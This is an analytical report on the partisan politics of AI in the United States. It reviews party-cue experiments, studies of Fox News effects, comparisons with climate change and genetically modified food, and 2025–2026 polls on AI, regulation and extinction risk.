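Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why parties had left AI alone. The speeches mostly weakened people's existing beliefs, with the optimistic one reassuring pessimists and the pessimistic one worrying optimists. A party that wants to motivate its supporters would gain little from such an issue. Parties also can't tell whose votes to seek, because nobody knows who will gain and lose from AI. The pessimistic speech didn't raise support for redistribution noticeably more than the optimistic one did, so a centre-left party would struggle to turn fear of AI into support for its usual policies.

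They also conclude that the speeches reduced polarisation, but they measured something different from a gap between parties. Their index multiplies the share of optimists by the share of pessimists and then by 4, so it equals 1 when people divide evenly into two camps and 0 when one camp is empty. Before the speeches, about 16 per cent of participants with a view were optimists and 52 per cent were pessimists:

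4 × 0.16 × 0.52 ≈ 0.33

Among those who signed on Change.org, 12 per cent chose the optimistic petition and 36 per cent the pessimistic one:

4 × 0.12 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17

The index almost halved, but this compares thousands of people's beliefs about jobs with the petition choices of 320 of them, and does not account for which party they supported. In the larger group who only said what they would sign, the index fell after the optimistic and balanced speeches and rose very slightly after the pessimistic one.

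The effects on willingness to sign roughly doubled when Battiston and colleagues kept only participants who made fewer than three mistakes on questions about the speech. They suggest that their main estimates may be too low. This is doubtful because the control group read no speech and answered no such questions, so careless readers were removed only from the other groups. That makes the comparison unfair, since careful readers might be less inclined to sign petitions whatever they had read.

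When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the speeches no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences. Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, but the effect of a single speech would probably have faded anyway.

Borwein and colleagues are more worried about politicians. According to Dolan, their findings suggest that politicians could easily exploit the public's divided beliefs about AI and turn technology policy into a highly polarised issue. The two conclusions are compatible, because Battiston and colleagues tested only speeches with no named speaker, and the same speeches from Trump might deepen those divisions.

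### From one sentence to a whole article

Barber and Pope's participants read one sentence about a policy and one about Trump. News articles contain much more information about a proposal and often mention the parties' positions only in passing. For *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) prepared two versions of each of 70 real articles about political proposals, one with the party cues and one without. The plan in an early description of the design, *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?*, was to use articles from the Associated Press, which supplies news to many other outlets. Skytte tested the articles on 12,177 Americans and found that the cues had mostly modest effects on their opinions.

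This is consistent with Barber and Pope. An article gives readers facts about the policy, which weaken the effect of cues, and subtle cues are easier to miss than a sentence that begins with Trump's name. Someone who learns about an AI bill from a full news report may therefore follow Trump's position less closely than someone who sees only his post about it or a clip of a host repeating it.

Readers of real news may already know where the parties stand, so removing the cue from one article may make little difference. Suppose 60 of 100 Republicans know Trump's view of a bill and have already followed it as far as they ever will. If hearing his view for the first time would move a quarter of the other 40, an experiment would find an effect of 10 points. His influence on the whole group could still be about 25 points, most of it from before the experiment.

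AI was a new political issue in 2024, so few people could have known the parties' positions, and a cue could have a larger effect. Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, so an experiment that now tells Republicans his view may find a smaller effect because many have already heard it. But not all Republicans had understood his view. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, only 42 per cent of Republicans thought that Trump put innovation before safety, while 28 per cent thought he put safety first and 30 per cent were unsure.

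The same poll suggests that Republicans don't automatically extend their approval of Trump to his AI policy. Among Republicans, 77 per cent approved of his job performance, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI, with most of the rest unsure. And 73 per cent said they put safety first. However, the poll was taken only a day or two after his posts, and those who were unsure could still adopt his position later.

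Experiments also differ in how much effort they ask of people. Signing a public petition takes more effort than agreeing with Trump in a survey, and phoning a senator takes even more. The speeches in Battiston and colleagues' experiment changed opinions in the expected directions, much as cues do, but did not make people more willing to act. A cue from Trump could similarly change what Republicans tell pollsters about an AI bill without changing how many of them contact Congress about it. Senators who judge public opinion by phone calls rather than polls might not notice the change.

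### Trump's name on AI policy

No experiment published in 2026 seems to have told one group that Trump, Steve Bannon or a leading Democrat supports an AI safety rule while telling a control group nothing. Campaigners have instead put Trump's name in polls. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, surveyed about 750 Republicans in May and presented the idea that Trump could sit down with China and force it to accept American rules on AI. Everyone apparently saw his name, so the answers can't show how much support it added. His name may not have been needed to win support, because 85 per cent supported independent security audits of advanced AI companies in a question that did not mention him.

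Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, asked voters about the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. When it first asked, without naming a sponsor, 57 per cent of Democrats sided with the states. It then told Democrats that the ban came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress, and about 70 per cent wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. Trump's name may explain some of the increase, but the questions also differed. The first was about people's own view of the ban, and the second was about what their leaders should do. A Democrat with no opinion on state AI laws could still want the party to oppose Trump.

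Two randomised experiments on related subjects suggest that people judge a message by the party they connect with its source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers warned some participants that a chatbot favoured the other party and showed them a photograph of Sam Altman with either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive. The chatbot was arguing about economic policy rather than AI, but Republicans who think Anthropic is on the Democrats' side may discount its warnings about AI in the same way.

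*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* found that corrections made vaccines seem less harmful only when they came from someone in the participant's own party, and this was equally true of Democrats and Republicans. If warnings work the same way, Steve Bannon could persuade Republicans that AI is dangerous but Bernie Sanders could not. Warnings may work differently, though, because they are meant to alarm people, while the corrections were meant to calm them.

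In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) planned an experiment on AI and political identity. It would have 600 to 800 people think about their economic group, their cultural group or neither. They would then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI, and give their views on policies such as job retraining and national security. The experiment was due to finish on 1 November 2026, but its public registration, last updated on 6 September, contains no results.

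Wang's experiment does not vary the party or the politician, so it won't show whether Republicans follow Trump on AI. It is also rather small, so it can reliably detect differences in how people from economic and cultural groups react only if they are about half a standard deviation or larger. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot had an effect of only 0.36 standard deviations, so Wang could easily miss a real difference of ordinary size.

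## What partisan media did to beliefs about climate change and COVID-19

Partisan television can change what viewers believe and how they vote. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, it probably also changed how soon they took precautions. Most of these effects are modest, and in one experiment they had almost vanished two months after people stopped watching an unfamiliar channel. Hardly any of this research concerns AI, so it is useful only as far as AI resembles the subjects it covers. The most common comparison is with climate change, and some conservative commentators make it because they think both alarms are false.

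### Fox News, town by town

People who watch Fox News vote Republican more than other people do, but this could be because Republicans choose to watch it (selective exposure). To test whether watching changes votes, economists look for natural experiments, in which access to the channel is nearly random.

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used the channel's uneven spread across towns as a natural experiment. Fox News launched in October 1996 and had to persuade local cable companies to carry it. By November 2000 it had reached a fifth of the towns in the study's sample, and its availability depended heavily on which cable company served the town. AT&T Broadband offered Fox in 32.5 per cent of the towns its affiliates served, while Adelphia, which signed a deal late, offered it in 7.5 per cent. Similar towns could therefore differ in whether they had Fox News for reasons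 unrelated to their politics.

Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns where Fox had arrived than in towns where it had not. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no such trend in the Fox towns from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996, which suggests that Fox had not simply gone to towns that were already moving right.

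Most people in these towns did not watch Fox, so a half-point change across a whole town implies a larger effect on viewers. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting anyone who remembered watching in the past week as a viewer. When they counted only people who had recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary, the estimate was 11 to 28 per cent. The Republican vote also rose in Senate races, most of which Fox did not cover, so viewers seem to have moved towards the party in general. A channel might similarly influence what its viewers think of AI regulation without broadcasting much about AI.

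In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found that nearly 40 per cent of the places the earlier study had counted as lacking Fox on cable in 2000 did have it. Correcting this error reduced the estimated effect to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

Their own method relied on channel numbers. People watch a channel more when it is number 25 on their cable system than when it is number 65, and Fox's number depended largely on which slots were free when it joined. Satellite subscribers, who all had the same national line-up, did not watch more Fox in areas where its cable number was low, which suggests that cable companies had not given it low numbers because local people liked it.

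A typical difference in channel number (one standard deviation) added about 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week. It raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people whose viewing it changed. The same test for MSNBC, the liberal channel now called MS NOW, gave no clear result. Martin and Yurukoglu also estimated that without Fox, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The estimated effect grew because the channel gained viewers and moved to the right. The 2008 estimate is less certain than the results from comparing channel numbers, because it comes from a model of how viewing and opinion reinforce each other.

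In *Media Slant and Public Policy Views*, Djourelova, Durante and colleagues (2024) studied how cable news affects opinions on climate change, immigration, guns and abortion. They had GPT-4 classify 57,914 prime-time segments from Fox and MSNBC. On each issue, the share of segments with a left-leaning position was 37 to 54 percentage points higher on MSNBC. To estimate the effect of viewing, they compared survey answers from counties where Fox had different channel numbers. One standard deviation more Fox viewing lowered concern about climate change by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, even after they adjusted for people's party and ideology.

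That estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.28. The estimate is 13 times as large as the simple correlation between Fox viewing and climate views. Djourelova and colleagues think this is because people who watch Fox only when its channel number is convenient hold weaker opinions than devoted viewers. If they are right, partisan outlets are most persuasive to people who come across them by chance, which is how most of the audience for news influencers finds them.

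### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Broockman and Kalla, the political scientists who measured how many Americans watch partisan television, also ran an experiment that changed what some viewers watched. For the experiment, which they discussed with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN or MSNBC, and recruited people who were willing to switch channels for money. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that the 763 participants were overwhelmingly conservative, averaged 54 years old and watched about 14 hours of Fox's prime-time programmes a week.

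Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that Broockman and Kalla paid 304 people $15 an hour to watch CNN, while the other 459 participants carried on as usual. The paid group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week for most of September 2020. They had to pass quizzes about the programmes to be paid, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

They were still conservatives at the end of the month, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted for president. But they thought COVID-19 was more important, were more willing to support voting by mail, and were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer". They also became more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, though they didn't like CNN any better.

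Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to "partisan coverage filtering", in which each channel leaves out facts that would embarrass its own side. CNN covered Trump's failures on the pandemic far more than Fox did, and gave less time to his success in getting Israel and two Gulf states to normalise relations. If they are right, people who watch only one channel may be reasoning sensibly from incomplete information. A Fox viewer who has heard about Democratic donors to AI safety groups, but not about the attack on Hugging Face, could reasonably conclude that the alarm about AI is political.

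Two months after the payments stopped, most participants had stopped watching CNN and nearly all the changes in opinion had disappeared. Partisan television still matters, because regular Fox viewers return every evening and each programme renews the effect of the last. Nothing renews the effect of a burst of coverage that people don't normally see, like the AI warnings of September 2026, once the channels move on to other subjects.

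Views on climate change barely changed in the experiment. Most of the coverage that month dealt with the pandemic, racial protests and the election, so CNN's new viewers may have learned little about the climate. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* likewise describes the changes as limited to subjects the opposing channel covered.

The experiment may understate the effect of fully switching from Fox to CNN. According to Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, Broockman and Kalla did not tell the paid group to give up Fox, so participants could record its shows and watch them later. But the experiment also excluded anyone who refused to watch CNN at any price, and those people might have been harder to persuade.

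### Two Fox hosts and a virus

Hosts on the same side sometimes disagree, as Steve Bannon and David Sacks do about AI, and studies of Fox as a whole can't show what happens when they do. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) examines such a disagreement between Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity, who in early 2020 presented the two most popular opinion shows on American cable television. Hannity followed Carlson on Fox each evening, and in 2019 their shows were more alike than almost any other pair on Fox and MSNBC.

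Carlson spent much of his 28 January show on the coronavirus and kept warning about it through February. Hannity hardly mentioned it for most of that month, then played down the danger and accused Democrats of using it against Trump. By mid-March, after Trump had declared a national emergency, Hannity was treating it as seriously as Carlson. Both men covered the virus from a conservative point of view. Carlson blamed China, so his viewers could believe in the danger without siding with the Democrats.

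In April 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over. Compared with people who watched other Fox shows, Hannity's viewers reported changing their behaviour, for example by washing their hands more, four to five days later, and Carlson's viewers three to four days earlier. But cautious people may already have preferred Carlson, and people may misremember when they changed.

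The researchers compared county records of cases and deaths. In counties where Hannity's audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's, deaths were about 2 per cent higher on 21 March, 4 per cent on 28 March and 9 per cent on 11 April. The researchers adjusted for income, age, health care, past voting and the general popularity of Fox, but the counties could still differ in ways they didn't measure.

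Bursztyn and colleagues used the time of day to separate the hosts' effects from their viewers' tastes. Some people watch Hannity simply because his show is on when they turn on the television, and this happens more in counties where Fox is popular. The following table uses invented numbers.

| County | Fox's share of viewers | Hannity's audience if 50% of TVs are on | Hannity's audience if 60% of TVs are on | Difference |
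|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox is unpopular | 10% | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| Fox is popular | 30% | 15% | 18% | 3 points |

Watching television at that hour might itself affect the spread of the virus, perhaps by keeping people out of bars, and liking Fox might go with poorer health or less trust in doctors. The researchers controlled for both. They then looked at the extra audience Hannity gains where the viewing habit and Fox's popularity coincide. Differences in the virus's spread linked to that extra audience are much harder to explain by anything except his show. To keep viewers' feelings about Hannity out of the calculation, they measured the viewing habit among households that weren't watching Fox, and Fox's popularity at hours when neither man was on air.

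This method also linked Hannity's show to more cases and deaths. The timing supports the result, because the gap in cases began to shrink after the two hosts' coverage converged, and the gap in deaths followed about two weeks later. The result still depends on the assumption that no other cause of infection follows the same combination of habits, though a cause that also tracked the hosts' coverage week by week would be surprising.

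Viewers seem to treat opinion hosts as sources of fact. In a separate experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues had about 1,000 regular viewers guess a statistic, such as the unemployment rate, and let them choose a clip to help them. About 75 per cent of Fox viewers and 60 per cent of MSNBC viewers picked an opinion show over a news programme. Raising the prize for a correct answer from $10 to $100 made no difference.

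A Republican who listens to *War Room* and one who listens to *All-In* could therefore form quite different beliefs about AI, even though both support Trump. But Carlson and Hannity disagreed about a new disease on which few viewers had firm opinions. Viewers could also wash their hands without opposing the president, whereas some Republicans may now feel that supporting AI rules means opposing him.

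Online creators may influence their followers in much the same way as television hosts. John Marshall of Columbia University and his colleagues encouraged young Americans to follow progressive creators for about five months in 2024, and found that the participants' policy views moved to the left. Creators who mostly posted about non-political topics were at least as persuasive per video as openly political ones. This suggests that a campaign group may get good value from sponsoring a popular science show. However, the experiment was not about AI, and people encouraged to follow a creator may pay more attention than ordinary followers.

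### How climate change became a party issue

Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017* (Chinn, Hart and Soroka, 2020) found that, over the same period, climate articles in major American newspapers came to feature more politicians and fewer scientists. It also compared the words near mentions of each party. The University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* reports that those words became more distinct over time, which suggests that the parties increasingly talked about climate change in different ways. A reader in 2017 was therefore more likely than one in 1985 to learn each party's view from a single article.

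Merkley and Stecula's work on party cues suggests a backlash against Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with an automated analysis of news coverage, and found that scepticism about climate change, including among Republicans, tended to follow messages from Democratic politicians in favour of climate science. Big Think reports that the messages came before the changes in opinion, and that changes in opinion did not predict the messages.

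That order makes it unlikely that Democrats were merely reacting to public opinion, but the two could still have had a common cause. For example, an expensive climate bill could have prompted Democrats to give speeches and also given Republicans a reason to doubt the science that justified it. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans read a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from a Democratic or Republican politician. The results supported their conclusion that the source of a message can increase scepticism.

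Many environmentalists blame doubt about climate change on a long misinformation campaign by conservatives and industry. Merkley and Stecula, writing in *Debate* for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, reply that there is "relatively little evidence" that this campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. They describe the record of mainstream conservative outlets as mixed. Conservatives heard about the danger of climate change mostly from political opponents such as Al Gore, the former Democratic presidential candidate who made the best-known film on the subject.

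The Fox studies complicate this account because they suggest that watching the channel reduced concern about the climate. Both explanations could be right. Merkley and Stecula's data end in 2014, while Djourelova and colleagues use surveys from 2006 to 2021, by which time Fox had moved further right. A conservative channel can also spread a backlash against Democrats by showing its viewers what Democrats say.

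A team including the econometrician Jan Magnus modeled American opinion on climate change and found that social pressure mattered far more than news. When they simulated a country with only right-wing news, concern about climate change in Democratic counties rose slightly. This result comes from a model rather than observation, but it is a reason not to assume that television determines a county's opinions.

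### A technology that did not divide the parties

Views on the health risks of genetically modified food barely differed by party in 2016, although the issue had many features of a partisan dispute. Large companies were selling a technology that few people understood, activists warned of harm, and most scientists thought the products on sale were safe to eat. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 39 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats thought these foods were worse for people's health than other foods.

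Congress did not divide neatly by party either. In July 2016, a Vermont law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect. Within weeks, Congress replaced it with a weaker national rule, which passed with votes from both parties and was signed by President Obama. This preemption of state law, which Republican leaders also want to use against state AI laws, did not make food labels a lasting partisan issue.

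The most likely reason is that no president or party leader made opposition to modified food part of being a Democrat or a Republican. Labelling was also a cheap remedy that added little to the price of food, whereas cutting carbon emissions affects fuel, jobs and whole regions that depend on coal or oil. People who dislike a remedy have a motive to doubt the problem. If the cheap remedy is what kept the parties from dividing over modified food, safety tests for a few large AI models should divide them less than a halt to data centres would.

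### How far AI resembles climate change

Trump has dismissed the dangers of AI as he dismissed climate change, whereas no leading politician played that role for genetically modified food. The public can't easily check warnings about AI or climate change, so people have to decide whom to trust. The worst harms of AI also lie in the future, as those of climate change did when scientists first warned Congress about it in the 1980s.

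The biggest difference is who delivers the warning. Republicans heard about climate change mostly from Democrats, but they have heard about AI from Bannon, Megyn Kelly and Senator Josh Hawley as well as Bernie Sanders. Merkley and Stecula's findings give little reason to expect people to turn against their own side, but they suggest that a backlash could come later if Democrats become the main advocates of AI rules and Republicans who agree go quiet. A Democratic politician who wants a law regulating AI might therefore help it more by letting Hawley speak first.

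Industry insiders also lead the warnings about AI, which should make the warnings harder to dismiss as an attack on business. This advantage looks small, since executives' warnings did not convince conservatives in the Engagious dial tests. Insiders can also become associated with a political party, as Anthropic has among many Trump supporters.

Events may do less to settle the argument over AI than they did over COVID-19. By the middle of March 2020, Hannity could not go on playing down a disease that was closing schools and filling hospitals. There is no daily measure of how close people are to losing control of AI, so a host who overstates or understates that risk could go on doing so for years. Voters can see smaller harms more easily, by checking an electricity bill or reading about a hacked company, and may trust that evidence over a host. But they can't learn from it how likely AI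 is to cause human extinction.

Partisan television has probably changed beliefs about AI less so far than the Fox studies would suggest. Those studies measure the effects of years of viewing on subjects that Fox covered with a consistent slant, whereas its coverage of AI in September 2026 was mixed. If Fox took a more uniform position on AI and repeated it nightly, its coverage would be more like the coverage that changed opinion on climate change.

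Climate opinion also took decades to divide, while the dispute over AI extinction warnings became a major partisan issue only in September 2026. Researchers could use Chinn and colleagues' counting method to check whether politicians are displacing scientists in AI coverage, which would be an early sign of the same process. ABC's bulletin of 14 September, which opened with the president, would count as one example.

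## Opinion polls and the gap between Republicans and Democrats

Most supporters of both parties want more regulation of AI. The parties differ more in their views of the technology itself. A few years ago Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did, but by 2026 they had a more favorable view of AI and most AI companies. Poll results differ on which party voters trust on AI, mainly because many voters trust neither. Republicans seem to have warmed to AI in the weeks after President Trump called its dangers a hoax, but the polls that show this are too small to be conclusive.

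### Measuring a partisan gap

The partisan gap, the percentage of Democrats who give an answer minus the percentage of Republicans who do, depends heavily on the question. In *Trump and AI*, the mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans put safety before innovation, a gap of 7 points. In the same poll, 4 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of −36 points. People can cite the first figure as evidence that the parties agree about AI, or the second as evidence that they disagree, but answers to the second question partly reflect opinions of Trump.

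Gaps are also less precise than the headline figures in the same poll. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,117 adults in May, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. The margin was 5.9 points for the 412 Republicans and 5.8 for the 486 Democrats. For the difference between the two groups it is

√(5.9² + 5.8²) ≈ 8.3 points

This margin applies to answers near 50 per cent and is slightly smaller for percentages much higher or lower. Even so, the 7-point gap over safety could be due to chance.

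Pollsters also differ over who counts as a Republican. AP-NORC and Pew include independents who lean towards the party, while Morning Consult left them out when it surveyed 750 Republican voters for ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Others group people by how they voted. In September, Navigator Research, the progressive polling project, found that 47 per cent of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 48 per cent unfavourably. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the split among people who had voted for Trump in 2024 was 50 to 44, a 7-point difference in net favourability from Republicans in the same poll.

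### AI in general

Pew has the longest series. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned. It uses data from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) and yearly totals from Pew Research Center (2026). The size of the gap in 2021 comes from Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025).

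| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | about 46% | about −15 |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | +1 |

The national figure barely changed between 2023 and 2025, but only because Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less so. These shifts had brought the two parties into agreement by June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, but that agreement may have been temporary, with Democrats on course to become the more worried party.

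The change of president could explain part of this, if people worry less about a powerful technology when their own side is in charge of it. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Few respondents can have compared American and European AI rules in detail, so many were probably saying which government they liked. These figures don't prove that Trump's return made Republicans less worried, though, since AI also changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025.

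In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Nine per cent were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021. Most of the rise in concern among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years after 2021, but concern has kept rising among younger adults.

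Republicans appear clearly more favourable towards AI than Democrats or independents. In Navigator's survey of 1,000 registered voters on 4–8 December 2025, AI's net favourability was plus 17 among Republicans, plus 2 among Democrats and minus 8 among independents (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*). In a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters on 17–20 April 2026, 53 per cent of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of independents had an unfavourable one (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

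These results don't contradict Pew's, since a Republican who uses a chatbot at work every day can like AI and still be more concerned than excited about where it is going. But these results show a weakness of the partisan gap as a measure, because it leaves out independents, who have the worst opinion of AI in both polls.

Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 26 per cent viewed AI favourably and 46 per cent negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). Fox's figures a few weeks later were 43 and 54 per cent. Only 3 per cent of Fox's respondents gave neither answer, compared with 28 per cent of NBC's, so much of the difference probably comes from people with mixed feelings, whom Fox's question pushed to choose a side.

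### AI companies

Republicans and Democrats have divided faster over OpenAI than over AI in general. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports the May 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of the country's most visible brands. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. These gaps are differences in reputation scores rather than in percentages of people, so they can't be compared directly with the other gaps in this section.

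Some of the widening has little to do with AI. X belongs to Elon Musk, whose net favourability in October was minus 20 among all Americans and plus 31 among Republicans, according to Navigator Research. Republicans who give X a high score and Democrats who give it a low one may be thinking of Musk's politics.

Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats in May and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Republicans liked most AI companies better than Democrats did, and they might have felt the same about Anthropic if Trump had not ordered federal agencies to stop using its products earlier in the year. The small gap therefore isn't strong evidence that Republicans ignored him. The poll also came four months before Jacob Coxon's resignation, when Anthropic became much more closely associated with extinction warnings.

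Few people in either party trust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in them, including 45 per cent who had none. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), from August, likewise reports that the public dislikes AI companies and thinks they have too much influence over lawmakers. Republicans can therefore view the brands more favourably than Democrats do and still be quite suspicious. Steve Bannon appeals to this suspicion when he attacks "tech bros".

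### Danger to humanity

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI differ widely, mostly because polls word the question differently. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Four months earlier, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

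Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could truthfully tell Quinnipiac they were concerned and tell *The Argument* that extinction was unlikely. Coxon's warning and the other events of September may have raised the later figure too, but they can hardly explain a 46-point difference.

Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Still, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

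The clearest party difference appeared in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". The interviews began four days after Trump's first posts about a hoax, so Republicans may have been following him, or they may equally have been less alarmed all along, as their warmer view of AI would suggest. The question also covered every kind of risk, so a Democrat who answered "very serious" could have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

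September's warnings did not make people more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. In March, 55 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure at the end of September was 53 per cent.

### Regulation

Republicans and Democrats come closest to agreeing on regulation, although the gap may be growing. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews on 1–5 October, found that 66 per cent of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less.

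| Want more regulation | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 63% | 74% |
| Independents | 52% | 56% |
| Republicans | 59% | 61% |
| Partisan gap | +4 | +13 |

Support for regulation rose in both parties between the two polls, but the gap grew because it rose faster among Democrats. This is mild polarisation, and in October a majority of each party wanted more regulation. Each poll included about 400 people from each party, so the 13-point gap in October is too large to be chance, but the 9-point growth since December is about as large as its margin of error.

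Other pollsters found similar totals with differently worded questions. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on 1,074 likely voters interviewed on 16, 17 and 20 September, 64 per cent said the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61 per cent in March, and 26 per cent preferred to leave it to the free market. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

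Large majorities also want AI development to slow down. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of adults would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. When asked what AI companies in the United States should do, 30 per cent said to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent said to slow down. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents in AP-NORC's October poll thought AI was developing too fast. According to AP-NORC, majorities of both parties held this view.

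Sponsors can push such figures up through the wording of their questions. ARI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, asked Republicans to choose between statements by two members of Trump's circle. David Sacks's was "We've got to let the private sector cook", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's was "We're going to make sure that things stay safe". Republicans chose Bessent's by 71 per cent to 12. Almost anyone would prefer the statement that promises safety, so the result is weak evidence of which policies they support. On a plainer and more informative question in the same poll, 71 per cent wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17 per cent preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12 per cent wanted no testing standards.

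People who support more regulation also don't necessarily agree on who should do it. Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would most trust with the job. Independent experts came first with 48 per cent, ahead of a new federal agency with 33 per cent. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 per cent. A bill that gave the job to a new agency could lose the support of many people who had told a pollster they wanted more regulation.

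Data centres divide the parties more, at least as a national question. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites a September poll of 1,503 likely voters by *The New York Times* and Siena College. In that poll, 75 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans opposed building data centres to power AI, a gap of 28 points. When Navigator asked in the same month about building one in the respondent's own community, 63 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans were opposed, a gap of 10 points. Republicans may be more willing to support data centres as part of a race with China than to live near one.

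### Which party voters trust

In April, voters in the Fox News poll leaned towards the Democrats on AI. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that AI was the only issue on which Republicans led in the Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen described the Democrats' advantage as "significant". The table compares four polls that published figures for both parties.

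| Poll | Dates | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 4–8 December 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | 23% | 25% | about 52% |
| Fox News | 17–20 April 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | 51% | 46% | about 3% |
| Times/Siena | Released 15 September 2026 | 1,503 likely voters | 40% | 42% | about 18% |
| Navigator | 1–5 October 2026 | About 1,000 registered voters | 32% | 23% | 44% |

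The last column varies most. Nearly everyone in Fox's poll picked a party, while about half of the respondents in Navigator's did not. NBC's March poll was closer to Navigator's, with 33 per cent calling both parties inadequate on AI and another 24 per cent seeing little difference between them.

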